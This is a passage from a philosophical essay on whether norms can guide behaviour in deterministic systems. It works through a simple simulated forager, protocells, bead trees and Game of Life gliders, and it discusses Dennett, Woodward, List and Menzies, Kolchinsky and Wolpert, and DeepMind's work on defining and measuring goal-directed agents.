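Other modellers have looked for individuals whose boundaries also emerge from the dynamics. Eran Agmon, Alexander Gates, Randall Beer and others simulated chemical concentrations across space, in which a metabolism and a membrane help to produce each other. Some disturbances destroy the resulting protocell. After others, it repairs itself or settles into a different form that can also persist. The modellers can therefore map its viable forms and the transitions between them. This map defines viability by what the protocell can survive, without any rule specifying when it dies.

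Beer did something similar in the Game of Life, which is as deterministic as the forager's world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, although the grid cells that make it up change as it moves. Beer treated it as a minimal self-maintaining individual and sorted the possible disturbances from its surroundings into those that destroy it and those it survives.

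This sorting is a fact about gliders, not an observer's invention. But Di Paolo's adaptivity requires a system to detect that a disturbance is dangerous and compensate for it, and nothing in the glider does this. The same rule updates the same grid whether the glider survives or breaks up. The glider is therefore better evidence that deterministic dynamics can establish a standard of persistence than that anything follows that standard.

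### Entropy production and the autogen

Thermodynamic accounts are instead attempts to derive norms from a tendency that plainly affects what systems do. For Swenson, this is the tendency of energy flows to produce entropy as fast as possible.

Experiments by Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues make this look plausible. They put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and apply a high voltage. In one run at 26,000 volts, the beads formed a branching tree after 40 to 45 seconds, and entropy production rose sharply as it formed. Such trees repair themselves when damaged, move towards sources of charge and change shape to get round obstacles. The experimenters suggest that a tree behaves so as to persist. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), a comparison of three minimal models of norm-guided behaviour, raises the possibility that persistence is only a side effect. If the beads always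 move towards faster entropy production, the tree lasts because, with this voltage, dish and oil, those movements also happen to preserve it.

Froese and colleagues raise a different objection to Swenson. He agrees that living things often hold back from the fastest way of using up energy, and use stored energy to reach more distant sources. But they argue that a law that selects among the paths open now cannot favor a slower path on the basis of what it will make possible later. Swenson would have to explain where the stored energy came from, and how organisms came to use it so freely, before he could account for their ends by entropy production.

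Deacon's autogen, the hypothetical chemical system described earlier, does avoid running down. Deacon thinks the constraint holding it together makes it an individual and directs its chemistry towards preserving it. Froese and colleagues reply that the autogen just tends towards the opposite extreme, with no flow of energy at all instead of the fastest possible flow, and stays inert until something outside disturbs it. Deacon himself says that constraints do no work without a release of energy, which Froese and colleagues count in favour of their view that the chemistry does everything.

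### Whether the models only relabel happenings

Froese's complaint about normative labels applies to all these models. Even enactivists disagree about how much the labels matter. *Beyond Control* (2026) reports that some regard purposiveness as the core of the enactive approach, while others expect the mathematics of dynamical systems to replace talk of purposes.

The best reply is again that a fact remains when the word for it is deleted. For the simulated cell, the fact is that the metabolism can keep going from some combinations of [A] and [F] but not from others. On the identity view, the norm consists in this fact.

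The reply still has to show that such a fact can shape behaviour, and a modified forager can help. Suppose we replace line 1 of its program with a new rule: if energy is greater than the cell number plus 2, move one cell away from the food; otherwise, move one cell back. Each step outwards uses one unit of energy and adds one cell to the journey home, so the new forager goes further only if it could still get back afterwards. Left alone, it walks out to cell 4 and returns with 2 units of energy, just like the forager with θ = 6.

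Suppose that at step 3, when both foragers are at cell 3 with energy 7, a gust of wind carries them to cell 6. The forager with θ = 6 still has more than 6 units of energy, so it takes another step out. It turns round at cell 7 and dies at cell 1. The new forager turns round immediately and gets home with 1 unit left. Its movement depends on the relation between its energy and its distance from home, which determines whether it can get back. The old forager's movement depends only on its energy, and its threshold happens to suit a world without wind.

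This answers the objection that an organisational norm can only be a label. Barandiaran and Rama (2025) develop a richer version of the idea in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. They treat a goal as a constraint on other constraints, a temporary pattern towards which an agent's movements and sensations tend. They say teleological behaviour must begin in relation to the goal, adjust to disturbances on the way, and end appropriately, either by registering success or by giving up coherently. The gust of wind tests for something like this adjustment, and the two foragers get different results although their undisturbed runs are the same.

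Froese would answer that the new forager merely compares its energy with a different number. That is correct, but on the identity view the comparison is how the norm has its effect, so this is not an objection. It is harder for the identity view to explain why this relation is a norm when so many other relations between numbers are not. Enactivists answer that the system's existence depends on it. The forager is a poor example of such dependence, and critics doubt whether any simulated system's existence is really at stake.

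### Guidance in the present

*The Challenge of Normativity* argues that behaviour is norm-guided only if the system discriminates between better and worse at the time and acts differently as a result. It isn't enough that the behaviour happens to be good for the system, since natural selection or luck could explain that. The system need not be conscious or represent its goal. An animal may feel vaguely uncomfortable and start moving about before it has any idea what would help, and a simpler system might have an unfelt counterpart of this discomfort.

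By that standard, a system can have a norm without being sensitive to it. High levels of radiation are bad for people, but we can't feel them, so the norm against them doesn't guide us unless we have an instrument. Barandiaran and Egbert's cell gets around this problem by using food as a proxy for viability, since it can track food and more food usually means better prospects. *The Challenge of Normativity* regards this as real progress, but objects that the cell's tendency to seek more food is added from outside when it ought to come from the cell's own metabolism. The theory also has to explain how a single fast chemical reaction could respond to a norm that belongs to a pattern lasting through many reactions.

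The bead trees have the opposite weakness. They respond readily to differences in their surroundings, but it's doubtful whether they direct that response themselves. *The Challenge of Normativity* proposes checking which variables the tree both affects and is affected by. The distribution of charge on the oil is one, but the voltage source is not, because it drives the tree and the tree has no influence on it. The more the outcome depends on variables like the voltage, the more the experimenters are responsible for the tree's apparent success. The autogen does better on this point, because its own processes supply the constraints that preserve it. However, it can do little except reassemble itself. It has the right constraints because systems without them did not last, and it cannot adjust them to suit a new situation.

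All of these accounts may also start from too limited a norm. The philosopher Barrett asks whether valuing persistence alone could account for creativity, enjoyment or growth, since it only rules out what would end the system. García and Barandiaran offer a partial answer in *Varieties of normativity and mental health. An enactive approach* (2025), which *The Challenge of Normativity* describes as maximising variables related to viability. A cell would then have something to aim for even when it was in no danger. But its norms would still concern keeping an existing system going, and would not determine when it should become something different.

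*The Challenge of Normativity* ends with two requirements for minimal norm-following. The system must tend to follow a gradient that approximates its normative field, and variables involved in its own self-maintenance must direct that tendency. A deterministic simulation could meet both requirements, at least if simulated self-maintenance counts. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell would come much closer to meeting them if its metabolism steered it. But the causes in such a cell would be concentrations and reaction rates, so anyone who accepts Froese's demand for an effect of norms *as such* would find it no more satisfactory than the original.

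## The view that norms belong to the description of behaviour

Some people accept that the dynamics explain everything an organism or a simulated agent does, and think this explanation leaves nothing out. We don't think that a river has purposes or that lightning chooses its path to the ground. A candle flame helps sustain itself by melting the wax that fuels it, but we don't say that it values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, use these examples to ask whether scientists should describe living things any differently.

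### Maturana's purpose-free biology

Maturana's theory, as Villalobos and Ward present it, assumes that events in living things, like those in the rest of nature, happen without goals, without freedom to choose, and without regard to what is good or bad. Villalobos (2014), in *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind*, defends this as "strict naturalism", arguing that living beings are strictly deterministic and that agency, control and purpose are descriptions an observer projects onto them. On Villalobos's view, a bacterium contains only happenings, so it is no defect in models like the forager that they also contain only happenings, as Froese complains.

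Villalobos explains the appearance of purpose by stability, a system's tendency to return to a state or cycle after a disturbance. The forager with θ = 6 is stable against small disturbances. If a gust at step 3 carries it one cell further out, it turns round at cell 5, gets home with 1 unit of energy, eats, and resumes its usual loop. It compares its energy with 6 at every step, just as it would without the wind, but an onlooker might say that it noticed the danger and corrected for it.

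Enactivists accept much of this account of the dynamics. They agree with Maturana, for example, that an organism's movements affect what it senses as much as its sensations affect how it moves, so an observer can start the description with either. But Thompson also claims that this circular organisation gives the organism a point of view from which some things matter. Villalobos and Ward argue that this claim doesn't follow from the dynamics. They trace it instead to the thought that, since we are living things and experience ourselves as acting on norms, we have no reason to assume that other organisms lack them. They leave open whether enactivists could justify their view in another way. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a reply to a related article by Villalobos and Ward, maintains that enactivism does attempt a rigorous scientific justification.

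Maturana's followers can still talk about purposes as a kind of shorthand. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a compendium of his and Varela's ideas, describes a similar shorthand that biologists use when they say that a triplet of bases stands for an amino acid, which leaves out a long series of chemical steps. This is admissible if the omitted steps are regular. By the same standard, we can say that the forager with θ = 6 goes home to eat.

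Purposeful-looking behaviour is easy to produce. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* describes oil droplets that propel themselves along chemical gradients, and somebody who didn't know they were lifeless might think they were chasing food. But the paper argues that cognitive behaviour has to serve the system's own needs, and doesn't find this in the droplets. So we can't infer a purpose from movement alone, but this leaves open whether a bacterium has one.

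### Why a cell cannot be wrong

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2013) agree in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* that cells have no norms, but for a different reason. They think norms are real and only members of a community can follow them.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues start with dispositions. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. Manolo, a heavy smoker, is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. Then a doctor warns him about his lungs and he stops, although he still feels the urge to smoke. They conclude that a norm must be something other than a disposition, because it can stop someone from acting on a disposition. The norm also comes to Manolo through another person, and nobody can correct a bacterium in this way.

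They use an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that a solitary creature could not make a norm out of its own regular way of responding. A pupil who has learned to add 2 is asked for 1000 + 2 and answers 1004. He says he went on as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000" and so on. His interpretation fits every example he has seen. If following a rule only meant acting in line with some interpretation of it, neither he nor anyone else could ever be wrong. The proof that any deterministic behaviour is uniquely best for some goal leads to the same difficulty.

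A rule-follower must therefore be able to distinguish "this is correct" from "this seems correct to me". Heras-Escribano and colleagues believe that only someone whom others have corrected can do this. So following a norm requires a community that has shared standards and sanctions members who violate them.

This explains their title. They grant that a cell's behaviour is goal-directed and may fail to keep the cell alive, but they deny that this failure entitles us to call the behaviour incorrect, and they hold that we can't separate the cell's fault from the harshness of its surroundings. On their view, the cell can die, but there is no further sense in which it got something wrong.

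The forager with θ = 4 fits this description. Its last step away from the food is just another case of its disposition to walk outwards whenever its energy is above 4. Nobody has ever corrected the forager, and it can't register a mistake. The conclusion that it has no norm doesn't depend on determinism, since adding thermal noise would not give it one. If a deterministic program simulated a community whose members taught and corrected one another, the argument would need a further premise to show that they had no norms.

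Enactivists answer that a cell has more possibilities than being alive or dead. Barandiaran and Rama accept that any explanation by goals must allow for error, and Barandiaran and Egbert's regions of viability allow for degrees of error, since a cell can move the wrong way and still recover. Comparing a cell's movement with the normative field also helps separate bad luck from bad behaviour. This is a good reply to the title, but it doesn't give the cell any grasp of the difference between being right and seeming right, so enactivists would have to deny that following a norm requires that grasp.

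One of the three critics has since adopted a similar view. De Pinedo García (2020), in *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, now thinks that Wittgenstein ruled out only rules that no second agent could follow. On this view, Robinson Crusoe can make resolutions on his island and notice when he breaks them, and a frog that catches no flies dies whether or not anybody is watching. Even a creature that never belonged to a community can follow a rule, provided that a similar agent in its position could act in a similar way towards its goals.

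De Pinedo García still denies that norms are facts for scientists to discover. Calling a place good for a frog is an evaluation, which is different from reporting how much protein the place contains, even if the protein is what makes it good. He also distinguishes the frog, which cares about catching flies, from a toaster, which cares about nothing, and the forager is presumably more like the toaster.

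### The intentional stance and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives descriptions in terms of goals a more important role. We take what he calls the physical stance when we predict a system from the laws that govern its parts. We take the intentional stance when we ignore the parts and treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to Biehl and Virgo's summary of his test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), we should interpret a system as an agent if doing so lets us predict it better than the physical stance does. Being able to describe a system as an agent isn't enough, because we could describe even a stone as wanting to lie still. The description has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

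In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett holds that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data piece by piece. Anyone who knows how gliders move in the Game of Life can predict where one will be without computing the whole grid. The dynamics determine whether such a pattern exists, although the observer chooses whether to use it.

The description "It wants to stay alive" predicts the behaviour of the forager with θ = 4 poorly. We would expect the forager to turn round at cell 4, its last chance to get home, but it walks on. The same description predicts the forager with θ = 6 correctly in still air, but not when a gust carries it three cells out. The program is only four lines long and always predicts both foragers correctly, so a description in terms of goals saves very little.

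This view does better with the modified forager, which steps outwards only if its energy is greater than its cell number plus 2. Replacing the 2 with each whole number from 3 to 9 gives seven more foragers. In still air, the eight turn round at various points between cell 1 and cell 4. Yet "it gets home whenever it still can" is true of them all, however far out the wind carries them. Somebody who knows only this can predict which gusts they will survive without knowing which program is running. This is a modest example of the kind of pattern Dennett has in mind.

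Dennett and Villalobos could agree about every step of these runs and still disagree about what the successful description shows. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes Dennett's criterion to imply that the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. Villalobos regards the ascription as a projection even when it is useful.

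### When an observer can attribute beliefs and goals

Dennett's test is informal, and several researchers have looked for exact conditions. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, consider only a system's inputs and outputs. They pair the system with an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal the system can't observe. We may attribute the corresponding goal and beliefs to the system if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes" and need not resemble the real one.

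Every system passes this test for some environment. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good. A stricter test requires the system's behaviour to be the *only* best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic behaviour passes this stricter test for some environment, and that no random behaviour passes it for any. A random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if the mixture is best, each behaviour in it is just as good. The result assumes that we compare the system with every possible behaviour. If we compare only agents without memory, a random one can be uniquely best. Determinism is still no obstacle to attributing goals here, and when we compare every possible behaviour, a goal can specify exactly what a system will do only if the system is deterministic.

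The framework lacks the most important part of Dennett's idea, which is a way to say which of the many permissible interpretations is better or more natural. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* acknowledges this omission.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also take the agent's internal state into account in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They assume that the agent and its environment are deterministic, like the forager and its line of cells. An observer chooses a "good set", the joint states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of states that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. We can then interpret each of the agent's internal states in this group as a belief that the environment is in one of the conditions paired with that state in the group. They prove that an agent is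 a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it as updating such beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met.

For the forager, let energy be the internal state, the cell be the environment, and the good set be all the states in which it is alive. With θ = 6, the eight states of its loop form a set that it never leaves. Within the loop it has energy 7 only at cell 3, so a forager with energy 7 believes it is at cell 3. When the wind carries it to cell 6, this belief becomes false, and its fatal step outwards would have been safe if the belief had been true. The theorem also permits using every state from which the forager survives, and energy 7 then means "I am no further out than cell 4".

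With θ = 4, every run ends in death, so there is no suitable group and this forager is not a good regulator of its own survival. But an observer could choose "energy is 0" as the good set, and the forager fully meets that standard once it has starved. Anyone can test whether a system stays within a given set, but Virgo and colleagues hold that the choice of set is up to the observer, since it concerns what *should* happen. They mention that one might follow the enactivists and choose all the states in which the system still exists.

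Virgo and colleagues also admit that some interpretations are trivial. A doorstop qualifies as a good regulator, but it has only one internal state, so its "beliefs" never change. The forager falls somewhere between the doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The forager's attributed beliefs change at each step, but finding food is the only thing it senses.

### Whether our own reasons are idle

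If goals belong only to descriptions of behaviour, our own goals presumably do too. Froese objects that our reasons would then have no effect on what we do. Defenders of the descriptive view can respond in several ways.

Villalobos thinks that truly mental phenomena appear with language, and that people develop a private mind, which bacteria lack, by internalising language. But he includes human beings among the living systems whose behaviour is strictly deterministic, so his account of where reasons come from does not show what causal difference, if any, they make to behaviour.

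Heras-Escribano and colleagues would reject the charge, since they say a norm stopped Manolo from smoking. Kim's argument then applies to Manolo. The doctor's words were sounds that changed his nervous system, and those changes seem enough to explain why he did not smoke. Heras-Escribano and colleagues do not explain what the norm added.

On Dennett's view, Manolo's reason is part of a pattern in his behaviour. Someone who knows that he wants to protect his lungs can predict that he will also refuse a cigar and avoid a smoky bar. A list of nerve impulses would not make obvious what these actions have in common. So reasons can be indispensable in explanations, although Froese wants them to be causes as well.

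De Pinedo García rejects the choice between giving the mind a causal role and giving up talk of minds. He thinks this choice wrongly assumes that we use words only to describe things so that we can predict and control them. When Manolo says why he stopped smoking, he is also justifying what he did, which a complete list of causes would not do. This is a good reason to keep talking about reasons, but it does not establish that reasons as such affect how anyone moves. Most people would add that Manolo would still be smoking if the doctor had given him no reason to stop. Those who place norms in the description of behaviour can accept this, and whether it makes the reason a cause depends on what a cause is.

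## The view that norms make a difference even if everything is determined

Many philosophers would count the doctor's warning as a cause of what Manolo did. On their view, calling something a cause makes a claim about what would have happened without it, and such claims can be true even if everything is determined.

### Causes as handles

The philosopher James Woodward has worked this idea out in the most detail, in an account called interventionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that interventionism starts from the common-sense idea that if one thing causes another, we can change the second by changing the first in the right way. Such a change is called an intervention, and it sets one variable from outside without altering the rest of the causal structure.

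Correlation is not enough to show causation. Suppose the program shows a red light whenever the forager's energy is at θ or below. When the program runs without interference, the forager heads home whenever the light is on. But if we switch the light on by hand while the forager's energy is high, it keeps walking outwards. Low energy causes both the light and the walk home, much as low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm.

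Woodward therefore sets conditions on what counts as an intervention. Take the forager with θ = 6 at step 5, when it is at cell 3 with energy 5 and about to step towards the food. We pause the program, type 8 over the 5, and let it continue. To test whether energy causes the movement, we need four things to be true:

1. Our typing alone sets the energy, and the usual subtraction no longer contributes to it.
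2. Our typing doesn't affect the movement by another route, as it would if the same keystroke also changed θ.
3. Whatever led us to type doesn't affect the movement by another route either. This would fail if we typed only when we saw a gust coming.
4. The other causes of the movement, such as θ, keep their values.

With this change, the forager steps out to cell 4 instead of back to cell 2. In a deterministic system, the causal effect of the change is the difference between these two outcomes. If chance is involved, we have to compare average outcomes. Simulations are well suited to this because we can save the complete state, change one number and run the program again, whereas we can't return an animal to exactly the state it was in earlier.

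Interventionism doesn't require that a change could have come about naturally, so it doesn't matter that the energy could not have been 8 at that step, given how the run began. The moon's gravity causes the tides, even if no physical process could alter its pull without disturbing the sea in some other way, because we can still work out from Newton's theory how the tides would differ if the pull changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* reports that Alexander Reutlinger, a critic of Woodward, would drop Woodward's conditions and simply set variables by small "miracles", or local violations of law. Typing 8 over 5 is a miracle of this sort in the forager's world, since it breaks the rule once and the rule then applies as before.

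The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks causation disappears if we include the whole universe in the model, because nothing is left outside to intervene. Reutlinger disagrees, because we can still imagine the universe in a different state and work out what would follow. The dispute matters less for a simulated world, because a programmer outside it could intervene on it.

### What made the forager turn back

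List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, use the idea of difference-making against Kim's argument that a sufficient physical cause leaves no work for anything else. They concentrate on deterministic causation. On their account, a property makes a difference to an effect if it meets two conditions:

1. In every relevantly similar situation where the property is present, the effect occurs.
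2. In every relevantly similar situation where the property is absent, the effect does not occur.

Their example is a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg did not, because 100 mg would not have cured her, and neither did taking exactly 150 mg, because 200 mg would have cured her too.

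We can ask the same question about the forager with θ = 6 at step 5, when it has energy 5 and steps back towards the food.

| Candidate | Does it always step back if this is true? | Does it always step out if this is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy is exactly 5 | Yes | No, it also steps back with energy 4 |
| Energy is 8 or less | No, it steps out with energy 8 | Yes |
| Energy is 6 or less | Yes | Yes |

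Only the last candidate meets both conditions. Given θ and the rule, an energy of exactly 5 is sufficient for the step back, but it is more specific than the effect requires.

List and Menzies think that intentions are often related to brain states in this way. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. Their program used the recordings to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The relevant signals were average firing rates, and many different patterns of individual firings produce the same average. So if the exact pattern had been slightly different, the monkey would presumably have had the same intention and made the same movement. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the movement and the exact pattern did not. They call this downwards exclusion,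 because the higher-level cause rules out the lower-level one.

A higher-level property excludes the lower-level state as a cause when the effect would survive small changes in how that property is realised. Otherwise, the lower-level state may be a cause as well, or the only cause. Suppose we want to explain why the forager's energy is exactly 4 at step 6. The fact that its energy was exactly 5 at step 5 made the difference, not the fact that it was 6 or less. List and Menzies therefore argue that we have to look at the particular system to settle whether causes at one level exclude causes at another.

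"Energy is 6 or less" is still hardly a norm. A better candidate is the need to turn back, which the forager has when one more step outwards would make it impossible to get home. In still air, the forager with θ = 6 has this need exactly when its energy is 6 or less, so the need meets both conditions. But if we count situations with gusts of wind as relevantly similar, the need fails the first condition, because when the wind carries this forager to cell 6 with energy 7, the forager needs to turn back but walks on.

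The modified forager steps outwards exactly when it could still get home afterwards, and its need to turn back passes the test even with gusts. Suppose it turns back at cell 6 with energy 7. Those exact numbers did not make the difference, because it would also have turned back at cell 5 with energy 6. By List and Menzies's conditions, it turned back because it needed to, not because of its exact state. This reverses Kim's conclusion in a world where the state and the rule fix everything. One can still ask whether a need of this kind is really a norm.

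### Objections to causes as difference-makers

Kim would not accept these examples, because he thinks a mental cause must produce its effect, and production requires more than a pattern of what would have happened. List and Menzies reply that neither he nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose conception he adopts, explains what production is. It cannot just mean that the effect reliably follows. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, it reliably follows that he does not get pregnant, but the pill is not the cause. Difference-making, by contrast, has clear conditions, and controlled experiments test for it.

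This reply is good in general, but in a simulation, the computer's calculation of x(t+1) from the exact numbers in x(t) is an obvious candidate for production. Kim's defenders can say that the computer calculates with energy levels and cell numbers, never with needs. However, line 1 of the program first turns the numbers into a yes or a no, and the direction of the forager's next step depends only on that answer. So even in the step-by-step calculation, the exact energy no longer affects which way the forager goes after line 1 has run.

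Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, argues that the two conditions count too many things as causes. In the paper's example, Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Scientists draw a disk at random from a box holding one crimson disk and one blue disk. They draw the crimson one and show it to her, and she pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. So "the disk is crimson" meets both conditions, even though any shade of red would have made her peck. Similarly, if a device could set the forager's energy only to 5 or 8, "the energy is exactly 5" would meet both conditions.

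Jäger repairs the account by requiring, roughly, that a cause contain no unnecessary detail. Energy 5 entails that energy is 6 or less. If the forager's energy were 6 or less but not 5, it would still turn back, so its having exactly 5 was not required. On the repaired account, higher-level properties can still be causes, but List and Menzies can no longer claim that the exclusion principle is sometimes false. The account instead rejects the premise that every physical effect with a cause has a microphysical cause. Somebody who wants the forager's need to be a cause can accept this, since the account still counts the need, rather than the exact numbers, as a cause.

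Jäger's other objection is more of a problem for norms. The first condition is trivial unless we consider situations besides the actual one, and he complains that List and Menzies do not explain how many to include. They say, following Woodward, that this depends on the context and on the standards of the science concerned. For the forager with θ = 6, the choice decides whether its need to turn back is a cause, because the need meets the condition in still air but not with gusts. So people who agree about every possible run of the program may still disagree about what caused the forager to turn back.

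There is also a technical objection to using interventions on properties that supervene. Woodward's fourth condition requires us to hold other causes fixed, but we can't change whether the forager needs to turn back while holding its energy, its cell and the program fixed. Some philosophers conclude that interventionism supports Kim. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what we should hold fixed. This seems right, since it is contradictory for energy to fall to 6 or less while staying at 8. The debate has continued, and *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses Gebharter's argument that the theory of causal networks, on which interventionism relies, supports Kim after all. Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of higher-level causes succeeds, and says she would bet on Woodward's.

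### Raising the level at which the forager dies

These interventions all change the forager's state but not the standard of survival. We can also change the standard. Suppose the forager now dies when its energy reaches 3 instead of 0.

The forager with θ = 6 takes the same seven steps as before. It walks out to cell 4, turns round, and comes back as far as cell 1, where its energy reaches 3 and it dies one cell from the food. The new standard made a difference to whether it lived, but not to any move it made while alive. The modified forager dies in the same place, because its rule accounts for how far it has to walk but is still based on death at 0 energy.

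Of the ten foragers with thresholds from 0 to 9, the survivors now need a threshold of at least 7 instead of 6, because the energy left on reaching home, 2θ − 10, has to be more than 3. If we replace each dead forager with a copy of a survivor, the next generation will contain none that waits until its energy is down to 6 before turning back. So the standard affects how foragers move, but only through selection over generations, and the whole process can be deterministic.

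Millikan uses selection to explain biological functions. On her account, a thing's function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. A threshold of 7 copied from survivors has the function of getting the forager home alive. It keeps that function even when a gust of wind makes it fail, which is why we can call the result a failure.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause explains why a movement happens now, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger leads to that movement rather than another. When the energy of a forager with θ = 7 falls to 7, the fall triggers its turn for home. The deaths of foragers that turned back later are part of the structuring cause, because they explain why the remaining foragers respond to an energy of 7 in this way. The rule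 and the current state therefore only partly explain why these foragers turn back so early.

Dretske did not think natural selection was enough to give an individual reasons of its own. In his view, it explains why a population contains individuals of a certain kind, but not why a particular individual is wired as it is. He looked to learning to explain that. A forager that raised its threshold whenever it got home with very little energy would come closer to meeting his requirement, since its own past would explain its present behaviour.

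Accounts like these are also limited because a norm that depends on history can explain how a forager came to have its threshold but cannot make two foragers in the same state act differently. If a programmer types in a forager with θ = 7, it moves exactly like one that inherited the same threshold from ancestors that survived selection, even though on Millikan's account the typed-in threshold lacks the function that the inherited one has.

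### Information that a forager needs

We can also use interventions to find out which of the things an agent "knows" matter to its survival. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call the statistical information a system carries about its environment syntactic, and the part of it that helps the system continue to exist semantic. To find the semantic part, they scramble the correlation between system and environment, let the dynamics run as usual, and measure how much less viable the system is at a later time.

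Suppose food lies four cells to the left of a forager or four cells to the right, equally often. The forager starts with 6 units of energy and always walks in the direction set by a single bit, "left" or "right". The bit always matches the side with the food, so every forager arrives with 2 units left. We then scramble the bits by pairing them with food locations independently, while keeping half the bits at "left" and half the food on the left. Half the foragers now walk the wrong way and die after six steps. Survival drops from 100% to 50%, so the bit carried information that the foragers needed.

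Suppose the forager also had a second bit, which always matched the colour of the food but which the program never used. The forager would then have two bits of information about its surroundings, but only one would be semantic, because scrambling the colour bit would make no difference to survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the term "stored information" for information that is present at the start, like the direction bit. They use "observed information" for what is acquired along the way, such as what a bacterium learns by repeatedly measuring where its food is. Their measure of viability is based on entropy, because a living thing tends towards disorder when it dies. A dead forager just stops, so its survival rate is a more suitable measure here.

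None of this requires randomness in the program, because the probabilities come from the range of starting states we consider. But this also means we can't use the measure to assess a single run from a known starting state. If we already know that the food is on the left, there is no uncertainty for the bit to reduce.

Damian Sowinski and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, applied the method to a more realistic simulated forager in *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023). Their forager moves according to a sensor that detects food, and they measured its viability by its expected lifetime. As they added noise to the sensor, the forager's expected lifetime changed little at first, then fell steeply past a critical amount of noise. The forager could therefore lose much, but not all, of its information about its surroundings with little harm.

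In these experiments, the experimenter uses the norm of survival to determine which information counts as meaningful. The forager itself doesn't use the norm. It goes left because its bit is set to "left", and would do so even if going left were fatal.

### Avoidance and alternatives

Dennett argues in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that what an agent does can help it even in a deterministic world. He thinks people who feel otherwise, because whatever happens was inevitable, are confused. "Inevitable" means unavoidable, and deterministic worlds can contain things that are good at avoiding harm. He uses the Game of Life to show how avoidance can develop without any break in the game's rule, since one could in principle build patterns in it that get out of the way of approaching dangers.

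Dennett argues that a pattern can avoid being hit even if it was always going to get out of the way. He compares it to somebody who ducks when a ball is flying at his face, and who avoids being hit whether or not it was determined that he would duck. The obvious objection is that such a pattern was never going to be hit, so it did not avoid anything. But nobody can change what actually happens in the future, even in a world with chance in it, though we can make the future different from what it would have been if we had not reacted.

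In this sense, the modified forager avoids starving when the wind carries it to cell 6, and the forager with θ = 6 does not. This will not satisfy critics who wanted the modified forager to have been able to do something else from exactly the same state. But that is a different requirement from being able to avoid harm, and it is hard to see why failing to meet it would make the ability to avoid harm less valuable to an agent that exercises it reliably.

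In *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014), List goes further and argues that agents in a physically deterministic world can have real alternatives. We describe agents by their beliefs and intentions, and many physical states fit the same description. Those states may lead to different actions. So two actions can both be possible at the level of the agent, although only one is possible given the complete physical state.

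If we describe foragers only by their cell and energy, those with θ = 6 and θ = 4 have the same history up to step 4, so both continuations are possible at this level. One objection is that they only seem possible because we have left out θ. List answers that a higher-level description is not mere ignorance if our best explanations of agents depend on it. That may be true of people, whose behaviour we could hardly explain neuron by neuron, but it is not plausible for the forager, because θ is a single number and any good explanation of the forager's behaviour would include it.

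### Systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. They represent this in a causal graph that contains both ordinary variables, such as where a mouse goes, and the mechanisms that determine those variables. They also give a procedure for finding agents experimentally, by intervening on how actions lead to outcomes and checking whether this changes how the system chooses its actions.

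Under their definition, whether a system is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

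The definition gives the same result for the foragers. When we raised the level of death to 3, neither the forager with θ = 6 nor the modified forager changed its rule, and both died. The population did change, because selection left only foragers with thresholds of 7 or more. So the individual foragers are not agents with respect to survival by this definition, but a forager taken together with the selection that shaped it is. To qualify alone, a forager would have to adjust its rule when the consequences of its movements changed, which a deterministic program could easily do.

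Matt MacDermott and colleagues developed this approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They replace the yes-or-no definition with a graded measure, based on how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal. This brings them closer to Dennett and makes their measure more open to the objection that useful predictions do not show what is going on inside a system.

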